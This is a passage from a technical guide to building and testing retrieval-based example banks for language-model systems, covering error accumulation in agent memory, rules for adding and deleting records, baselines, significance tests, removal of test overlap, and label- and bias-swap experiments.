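A system that stores its own answers as new examples can gradually amplify errors. Suppose the shop adds every draft to the bank. A draft is wrong 10% of the time when the retrieved reply is right and 80% of the time when it is wrong. If a share e of the stored replies are wrong, the error rate of new drafts is

x = 0.10(1 − e) + 0.80e = 0.10 + 0.70e.

As new drafts come to dominate the bank, e approaches x, and both settle at 0.10 / 0.30 = 33%. Suppose the shop instead checks each draft before storing it, and the check keeps every correct draft and catches a share f of the wrong ones. The share of wrong replies in the bank then approaches

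e = (1 − f)x / (1 − fx).

| Wrong drafts caught before storage | Long-run error rate of new drafts |
|---|---|
| None | 33% |
| Half | 16% |
| 90% | 11% |
| All | 10% |

Catching half of the errors prevents almost three-quarters of the increase, because keeping a wrong draft out of the bank also prevents later copies of it. Tone accumulates in the same way, and a check for factual errors alone would let every curt reply through.

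Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, measured the copying effect on longer tasks in three agents based on GPT-4o-mini. One wrote code to answer questions about health records, another planned a car's path and the third identified attacks on networked devices. Each looked up between one and four similar past tasks to use as examples. The more similar a new task was to the retrieved ones, the more the agent's output resembled the stored outputs, which helped or hurt depending on whether those outputs were right.

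### Rules for adding and deleting records

Xiong and colleagues compared four rules for adding records to the bank: keep the bank fixed, add every completed task, add only outputs that a language model accepted, or add only outputs that passed a strict check. The strict check stood in for a human reviewer and compared each output with the known correct result.

| Successful tasks (%) | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
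|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed bank | 16.89 | 40.53 | 60.25 |
| Add everything | 13.04 | 32.48 | 60.00 |
| Add what a language model accepts | 31.35 | 37.03 | 60.67 |
| Add what passes the strict check | 38.86 | 50.94 | 63.33 |

Adding everything was worse than adding nothing, although the difference on network attacks was too small to matter. The strict check worked best for all three agents. The gains are probably close to the most that checking can achieve, because a working system rarely has the correct answer to compare against.

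The language model accepted 1,781 of the agent's health-record answers, but the agent answered at most about 750 of the 2,392 questions correctly, so at least 58% of the accepted answers were wrong. The agent still did much better than with its fixed bank of 100 examples, perhaps because the larger bank offered closer matches. The driving agent did worse with the same kind of check than with its fixed bank.

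To confirm that stored errors were causing the damage, the researchers repeated the driving runs with the same retrieved tasks but replaced the agent's outputs with correct ones. The gap between the ordinary and corrected runs widened over time when the agent stored everything or relied on the language model's judgment. With the strict check, the gap closed after about 2,000 tasks.

They also tested three ways of deleting records:

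- Deletion by use removes a record if the agent has retrieved it no more than a set number of times in the latest period.
- Deletion by results waits until the agent has retrieved a record more than n times, then removes it if the average quality of the resulting outputs is at or below a threshold.
- Combined deletion applies both rules.

Waiting for several retrievals keeps one unlucky result from removing a good record. Under the paper's formula, the combined rule removes only records that fail both tests. But the resulting banks are smaller than with either rule alone, so the system must have removed records that failed either test.

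This table shows the success rates when the strict check governed both adding and deleting, with the final number of records in brackets:

| Agent | No deletion | By use | By results | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health records | 38.89 (1,012) | 39.04 (302) | 42.65 (784) | 42.88 (248) |
| Driving | 50.94 (1,178) | 50.94 (467) | 51.81 (846) | 49.81 (323) |
| Network attacks | 63.33 (860) | 61.83 (148) | 67.67 (755) | 63.50 (82) |

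Deletion by use removed most of the records with little loss. Deletion by results improved success most consistently, mainly by removing records that looked similar to new tasks but needed different solutions. But this method depends on a reliable judge. When the language model made the decisions, the method lowered success on network attacks from 60.67% to 53.08% and on driving from 37.04% to 34.02%.

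Deleting examples based on use can also remove the only example of a rare problem. The shop may go months without a question about a recalled product and still need a good reply when one arrives, so it should exempt such examples from deletion.

### Storing records or storing lessons

Some agents store general lessons drawn from past tasks instead of the tasks themselves. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, argue that this gives errors another way to persist. An agent acts on a faulty lesson and later draws the same lesson from the record of its actions. Deleting the original lesson doesn't correct those records or any new lessons based on them.

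Their alternative, Anti-Persistence, stores only the records and outcomes. For each new task, it retrieves up to five records and either shows them directly, extracts actions to imitate, draws up a plan from successful attempts or writes warnings based on failures. The agent uses any resulting advice for that task and then discards it.

To choose between the four modes, the system looks up as many as ten similar past attempts and scores each mode by

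average reward + c√(ln N / m),

where N is the number of attempts found and m is the number that used the mode. The average gives more weight to closer and more recent tasks. The second term favours modes with few attempts, and c sets its strength. The reward is the task's outcome minus 0.05 for each extra model call needed to write the advice, so the system writes advice only when it seems worth the cost.

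Wang and colleagues tested Anti-Persistence with three language models on simulated household tasks (ALFWorld), online shopping (WebShop) and science experiments (ScienceWorld). After ten rounds of storing experience, its average success rate on new tasks was 59.9%, compared with 53.5% for retrieving stored records, 49.0% for retrieving stored lessons and 49.3% for retrieving both. It also used the fewest model calls on average.

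That comparison changes several things at once. A narrower test kept the method the same and varied only whether the agent discarded its advice or stored it for later tasks:

| Success on new tasks (%) | Advice discarded | Advice stored |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout, household tasks | 54.7 | 26.7 |
| Llama 4 Scout, shopping | 46.3 | 34.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, household tasks | 96.0 | 92.7 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, shopping | 54.0 | 47.3 |

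Discarding the advice worked better in all four cases, and it helped Llama, the weaker model, by far the most. This is good evidence against storing unchecked lessons. The evidence for the proposed cycle of errors is weaker, because Wang and colleagues found only an association between earlier faulty lessons and later ones.

Anti-Persistence keeps failures because it can use them as warnings, whereas the strict rule in Xiong and colleagues' study does not keep them. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, bad advice affected Gemini when it was presented as ordinary examples, but not when it was labelled as bad. An agent that stores failures should therefore record the outcome with each one and include it in the prompt.

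Correcting a mistake in conversation may also leave its stored copy in place. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Become Memories*, inserted a single error into each of 144 conversations with assistants that had long-term memory. They tracked how the error affected later replies through the memory and through the user's follow-up questions. Correcting the follow-up questions removed 27.5% of the remaining error, correcting the memory removed 70.2%, and doing both removed 98.3%. Some errors disappeared from ordinary replies but came back when the researchers asked about them directly. These assistants stored facts about a conversation rather than solved examples, but the shop faces a similar problem if an agent apologises for a bad draft and leaves the original in the bank.

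## Testing a retrieval system before relying on it

A system can score well on a test without retrieval being the cause, and its score may drop on real queries. Checking for both problems takes several tests, and their order matters because tuning the bank size is pointless if a fixed set of examples would work just as well. Before running them, the developer should split the solved cases into three parts: the bank, development queries for choosing settings, and test queries for the final comparison.

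### Compare with four baselines

The first three baselines use the same model, instructions and queries as the retrieval system, but with no examples, random examples or a good fixed set. The fourth leaves out the language model and returns the nearest example's answer, or the most common label among the k nearest.

To find a good fixed set, the developer can draw 20 random sets, score each on the development queries and keep the best. Only that set's score on the test queries counts, because the best of 20 noisy development scores is partly luck. A fixed set can be hard to beat. On the simulated apps discussed earlier, giving the agent the same handwritten record for every task produced over half of the gain that retrieving a record did.

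In *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) ran the other three baselines on sentences from party manifestos (49 categories), news reports of US protests (5) and reports of political violence in Pakistan (12). Every prompt defined the categories. The table gives F1 averaged over the categories, with more weight on common ones.

| | Manifestos, Mistral 7B | Manifestos, Llama 3.3 70B | Protests, Mistral | Protests, Llama | Violence, Mistral | Violence, Llama |
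|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 0.404 | 0.485 | 0.658 | 0.652 | 0.548 | 0.704 |
| Random examples | 0.396 | 0.490 | 0.615 | 0.610 | 0.635 | 0.732 |
| Nearest examples | 0.551 | 0.570 | 0.677 | 0.639 | 0.774 | 0.806 |
| Neighbours' most common label, no language model | 0.515 | 0.515 | 0.649 | 0.649 | 0.760 | 0.760 |

On manifestos, random examples made almost no difference, but similar ones helped a lot. On violence reports, random examples alone accounted for more than a third of Mistral's gain. On protests, Llama did best with no examples, which a developer who compared retrieval only with random examples would have missed.

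The last row shows how well the retriever does without the language model. A simple vote, which takes the neighbours' most common label, gave 75% of Mistral's gain over no examples on manifestos and 93% on violence reports. The language model helped mainly when the neighbours disagreed. On the quarter of manifesto sentences where the two leading labels were closest, Mistral was right 47.6% of the time and the vote 28.9%. When all the neighbours had the same label, the vote was right 93.8% of the time and Mistral 83.1%.

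In *Beyond the Vote*, Wang, Nie and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern on 19 datasets of table rows, such as financial and medical records. They retrieved eight rows by comparing the columns directly, without a text encoder. A vote that gave closer rows more weight averaged 85.50% correct, and the best of four language models, Gemma 3 27B, averaged 85.26%. Gemma beat the vote by 3.6 points when the rows' labels split four to four, but all four models did worse than the vote on average when five, six or seven of the eight labels agreed. A developer could therefore try using the vote when the labels agree and calling the language model only when they don't.

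### Check that the gain is not chance

Suppose the shop tests 1,000 messages, once with retrieved examples and once with random ones:

| | Random examples right | Random examples wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved examples right | 800 | 70 |
| Retrieved examples wrong | 40 | 90 |

Retrieval scores 87% and random choice 84%, a gain of 3 points. McNemar's test uses only the 110 messages on which one method was right and the other wrong. If the methods were equally good, each of these messages would be as likely to favour one as the other, like a coin toss. With b = 70 and c = 40, the statistic is

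(b − c)² / (b + c) = 30² / 110 = 8.2.

If the two methods were equally good, a value at least this large would occur about four times in 1,000 (p = 0.004). The standard error of the gain is √(b + c − (b − c)²/N) / N, where N is the number of messages. It is 1.04 percentage points here, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 1 to 5 points. The gain is probably real, but it could be much smaller or larger than the measured 3 points.

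With 100 messages and the same proportions, retrieval would do better on 7 messages and random choice on 4. The statistic would be 9/11 = 0.82, with p = 0.37. A fair coin tossed 11 times splits at least this unevenly 55% of the time. The confidence interval runs from −3.5 to 9.5 points, so retrieval might be worse than random choice.

For counts this small, Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, recommend a version called mid-p. It adds up the coin-toss probabilities directly but gives the observed split half its weight, which here yields p = 0.39. Mid-p did not produce false alarms more than 5% of the time in any of their 9,595 scenarios. They advise against the ordinary exact test and the version with a "continuity correction" because both miss too many real differences.

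A developer can estimate the number of queries needed before running the test. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives a formula that in this case becomes

N = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (d − g²) / g²,

where g is the true gain and d is the share of queries on which exactly one method is right. The constants correspond to a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the gain. With g = 0.03 and d = 0.11, N is about 950. With 100 queries, the chance of detecting the same gain is only about 15%.

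The calculation assumes that the queries are independent, which they aren't if some customers write several times. If each of 200 customers sent five messages, and the difference between the methods has a correlation of 0.2 between messages from the same customer, the developer should divide the statistic by 1 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.8, which gives 4.5 and p = 0.03. Kotawala found a similar effect in the top ten of one leaderboard, where the test was too small to reliably separate four of the nine pairs of neighbouring models, and six pairs after allowing for the grouping of questions by subject.

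The result also depends on which random examples each message received. Repeating the random run with several draws shows how much its score varies.

### Remove overlap between the bank and the test

Near-copies of test queries in the bank can inflate retrieval's score, as they probably did for KATE. Suppose 20% of the test queries have a near-copy in the bank. Retrieval gets 98% of these right and 75% of the rest, while random examples get 75% of both. Retrieval then scores 0.20 × 98 + 0.80 × 75 = 79.6%, a gain of 4.6 points, although it is no better than random examples on queries without a near-copy. If only 5% of real queries have one, the gain after launch will be about 1.2 points.

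Exact copies are easy to find. To look for near-copies, the developer can find the most similar bank example for each test query and read the closest pairs. *StepGuard* (2026) compared the training and test data of a safety model this way and found a similarity below 0.90 for at least 99.7% of the test instructions. *Can Large Language Model Agents Learn by Watching Tutorial Videos?* (2026) used four measures, including shared word pairs and TF-IDF, and counted a score of 0.8 or more on any of them as a near-duplicate. These cut-offs don't carry over to another encoder. As *StepGuard* cautions, similarity can't show whether the overlap affected the score. To find out, the developer has to remove the matches from the bank and run the test again.

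The amount of overlap a developer finds between test and training data depends heavily on what they compare. In a public dataset of sentence pairs, *Annotating Training Data for Conditional Semantic Textual Similarity Measurement* (2025) found 27% of the individual test sentences in the training data, but only 0.4% of the complete pairs.

A similarity cut-off can also miss overlap that comes from a shared source. When Mishra and colleagues removed examples with a similarity of 0.85 or more to the query, F1 changed by at most 0.008. When they removed every example from the query's own manifesto, Mistral's score fell from 0.551 to 0.483, still well above the 0.396 with random examples. The shop should likewise keep each customer's messages entirely in the bank or entirely in the test. Using older messages for the bank and newer ones for the test also better matches how the system will work.

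Near-copies can be a legitimate part of the task. Pramov, Ma and Patel (2025), in *DS@GT at CheckThat! 2025*, entered a competition to rewrite social media posts as short factual claims. Many test posts closely matched ones in the training data. Their system reused a training post's claim when the new post was similar enough, and otherwise gave GPT-4o-mini the three nearest examples. It came first in 7 of the 13 languages with training data but did poorly in languages without any. Pramov, Ma and Patel couldn't tell whether the overlap was a mistake by the organisers or reflected how often people repost the same text. If real users repeat themselves, the developer should report separate scores for repeated and new queries and weight each score by how common that kind of query is in real traffic.

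Cleaning the bank doesn't help if the answering model was trained on the test. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) gave models a few solved examples and a test question, then had them continue the text. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from Baidu, reproduced 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a coding test, and 80% of those in GSM8K, along with their reference solutions. Counting the reproduced items as wrong lowered its average over 20 tests from 85.2 to 68.6. A model that has memorized the answers leaves little for retrieval to improve, so a public test can make a useful retriever look worthless. Testing on recent private queries avoids this problem.

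### Change one setting at a time

After removing the overlap, the developer can test different values of k, the bank size and the diversity weight α on the development queries. Changing one setting at a time shows which one caused a difference in the results.

To test bank size, Wang and colleagues put the training cases in a random order that began with one case from each class, then used the first 16, 32, 64 and so on, up to the full set. The banks were therefore nested, with each containing all the smaller ones. With k fixed at 8, the vote rose from 72.8% with 16 cases to 85.5% with the full set, and Gemma 3 27B rose from 72.7% to 85.3%. They repeated this with five random orders, which guards against a lucky first few cases.

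Mishra and colleagues chose the number of examples, k, that scored best on each dataset's development set and used it for the final test. On the manifestos development set, Mistral scored 0.559 with three examples and 0.580 with eight, so they chose eight. On the test set, the scores were 0.549 with three and 0.551 with eight. Three examples would have done about as well and used fewer tokens.

The wording and layout of the prompt should stay the same while k varies. Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026) proved in *Demonstrations, CoT, and Prompting*, under simplifying assumptions, that the effect of the instructions generally shrinks exponentially as the number of examples grows. If a developer rewrites the instructions and raises k at the same time, a gain at low k may come from the rewrite.

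Testing one setting at a time can miss good combinations. A larger bank tends to return more repetitive sets, so the developer should choose α after settling the bank size. Trying many settings also makes it more likely that one will look better by chance. If 20 independent changes have no real effect, the chance that at least one looks significant at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%. The final comparison should therefore use the test queries, which were not used to choose the settings.

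### Change the labels

Even a system that passes these tests might be ignoring the labels in its examples or copying them blindly. Rostami (2026), in *In-Context Collapse in Vision-Language Models and How to Mitigate it?*, separates these possibilities with three versions of each prompt:

- In the standard version, every example has its true label, such as "cat" for a picture of a cat.
- The shuffled version mixes up the labels among the examples. If accuracy hardly changes, the model is not using the link between each example and its label.
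- The renamed version replaces each label throughout with an arbitrary word, such as "blorp" for every cat. The model can't know these words from training, so it can beat chance only by using the examples.

Rostami also measures the copy rate, the share of answers that repeat the label of the last example in the prompt.

The study tested 11 open models, with 0.5 to 11 billion weights, on sorting pictures into four classes. The table shows results for five of them on ordinary photographs. "With examples" means with the largest number of examples in Rostami's summary for that model, either 8 or 16. Random guessing would score 25%.

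| Percent correct | True labels, no examples | True labels, with examples | Renamed labels, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 94 | 44 | 35 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 84 | 24 | 16 |
| SmolVLM-2B | 80 | 73 | 31 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 96 | 79 | 80 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 96 | 96 | 61 |

Correctly labelled examples made eight of the eleven models worse on the photographs. Qwen2-VL-2B fell from 94% to 43% after a single example, though it still answered with valid labels. It scored about the same with true and shuffled labels, and it barely learned renamed labels. SmolVLM-2B lost little accuracy but also learned almost nothing from the examples. The two 7B models could learn new labels, although one of them lost 17 points when the examples had true labels. Each score comes from a few dozen pictures, so differences of less than about 10 points mean little.

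Amazon's Nova Lite and Nova Pro and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 kept their accuracy on photographs when given examples. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, fell from 88% without examples to 12% with four, then partly recovered. All four commercial models still learned the renamed labels, scoring 50–89% with eight examples. Their prompt was stricter in the renamed version, so Sonnet's two results are not directly comparable.

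With four equally common classes, the baseline copy rate is 25%, because the last example's label is right for a quarter of the queries and even a perfect model would match it on those. With one example, Qwen2-VL-2B's copy rate was 83%, and copying can account for nearly all of its errors. With more examples, the rate fell to 35–42%, so copying the last label explains only part of the remaining errors.

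Rostami's examples were balanced samples, so these tests need some changes for retrieved sets. Retrieved neighbours often share a label, and shuffling the labels changes nothing if all five are "Delivery". In Mishra and colleagues' sets, the most common label covered 53–76% of the examples on average. Exchanging two labels throughout the bank, such as Delivery and Billing, works better than shuffling. Passing the test with renamed labels is also weaker evidence than it is with balanced samples, because a model that copies the nearest example's label would pass. A test for copying should compare the model's answers with the nearest example's label, especially where that label is wrong. Placing that example first in some runs and last in others separates the effect of similarity from that of position.

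Mishra and colleagues swapped pairs of labels in this way, keeping the retrieved texts and their order, and counted how many answers in each pair switched to the other label. Without definitions, 69% of Llama's answers switched between "protest" and "rally", and 89% between "assassination" and "terrorism". Including the original definitions lowered these figures to 20% and 79%. Written definitions can therefore protect much less against wrong labels on one task than on another.

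In the same experiment, when the definitions of "protest" and "rally" were swapped but the examples kept their old labels, Mistral's F1 under the new definitions was only 0.221. Relabelling the examples to match raised it to 0.567. A moderation team that rewrites its policy should therefore update its example bank at the same time.

### Swap tone, author group or length

Models can pick up traits from examples along with the task, so a further test is to change one trait of the examples and keep their content. The shop's curt reply, "Send a photo of the fault. No photo, no refund", could become "Sorry about the fault! Please send us a photo of it, as we need one to give you a refund." The developer rewrites all the retrieved replies this way, keeps the queries and the order of the examples the same, and compares the model's answers under the two versions. People who don't know which version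 produced each answer can rate its warmth. The developer should also count how often the decision changes, for instance from granting a refund to refusing one.

A second rewrite that keeps the curt tone but uses different words serves as a control. If the friendly version changes 6% of decisions and the reworded curt version changes 5%, most of the changes come from rewording or from randomness in the model's output. The direction of the changes also matters, because if 30 answers switch to a refund and 30 switch away from one, the tone affects individual customers without changing the overall refund rate.

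The website that moderates posts can test for unfair treatment of a dialect by writing each post in two versions, one in the dialect and one in standard language. A person who knows the dialect should check that they mean the same thing. The developer then runs both versions with both sets of retrieved examples. Suppose these are the shares flagged as violations:

| | Examples retrieved for the dialect version | Examples retrieved for the standard version |
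|---|---|---|
| Dialect version of the post | 30% | 14% |
| Standard version of the post | 26% | 12% |

Changing the examples moves the rate by 14 to 16 points, while changing the post's wording moves it by only 2 to 4. Most of the problem therefore comes from the retrieved examples, and replacing the answering model would probably not solve it. If the wording had moved the rate more than the examples did, the model's own reaction to the dialect would be the most likely cause.

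To test the effect of length, the developer can compare short and long versions of the example outputs, keeping the facts and steps the same. Accuracy needs measuring separately from answer length.

### Log what the system retrieves

Tests before launch can't cover every query, so the system should log the examples it retrieved for each answer, their order and similarity scores, and the versions of the encoder, bank and prompt. If staff add their later corrections to the log, they can trace an error back to a stored example.

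Counting how often each example is retrieved reveals the bank's hubs. If the shop answers 10,000 messages a month, an example that appears 2,000 times is in a fifth of all prompts, so staff should check it first for errors. They should also compare the counts with the mix of queries, since an example about late parcels may be retrieved often just because many customers ask about them.

The log should also record the department, language or dialect each query comes from, so the developer can check how often the retrieved set for each group contains an example with the right label. In Mishra and colleagues' development data, the retrieved set contained one for 94% of protest articles overall but for only 12% of those in the "demonstration" category. Average scores can hide such a gap. On the protest test set, retrieval raised Mistral's F1 from 0.658 to 0.677 when common categories counted for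 more, but lowered it from 0.437 to 0.430 when every category counted equally.

Mishra and colleagues worked with research datasets in which every text had a known category. A live system rarely has that information, so staff need to label a sample of queries from each group, including small groups that a random sample would mostly miss.

### Trace a symptom to its cause

| Symptom | Likely causes | Test that separates them |
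|---|---|---|
| Retrieved examples do no better than random ones | The bank lacks useful examples, or the encoder doesn't find them | Have a person choose the best examples in the bank for a sample of queries |
| The language model does no better than the neighbours' vote | The neighbours already settle the answer, or the model uses them badly | Compare the two on queries whose neighbours disagree |
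| Accuracy drops after launch | The test contained near-copies, or the queries have changed | Rescore the old test without near-copies, then score a sample of new queries |
| A larger bank gives worse answers | The new examples are poor, or they displace better ones | Retrieve from the old and new parts separately, using the same number of examples from each |
| Exchanging labels in the examples changes nothing | The model ignores the examples, or the instructions override them | Remove the definitions and rename the labels |
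| One group's posts get flagged too often | The retrieved examples are skewed, or the model reacts to the group's language | Exchange the retrieved sets between matched posts |
| Replies become curt | The examples are curt, or the customers' messages are | Rewrite the examples in a friendly tone and keep the messages |
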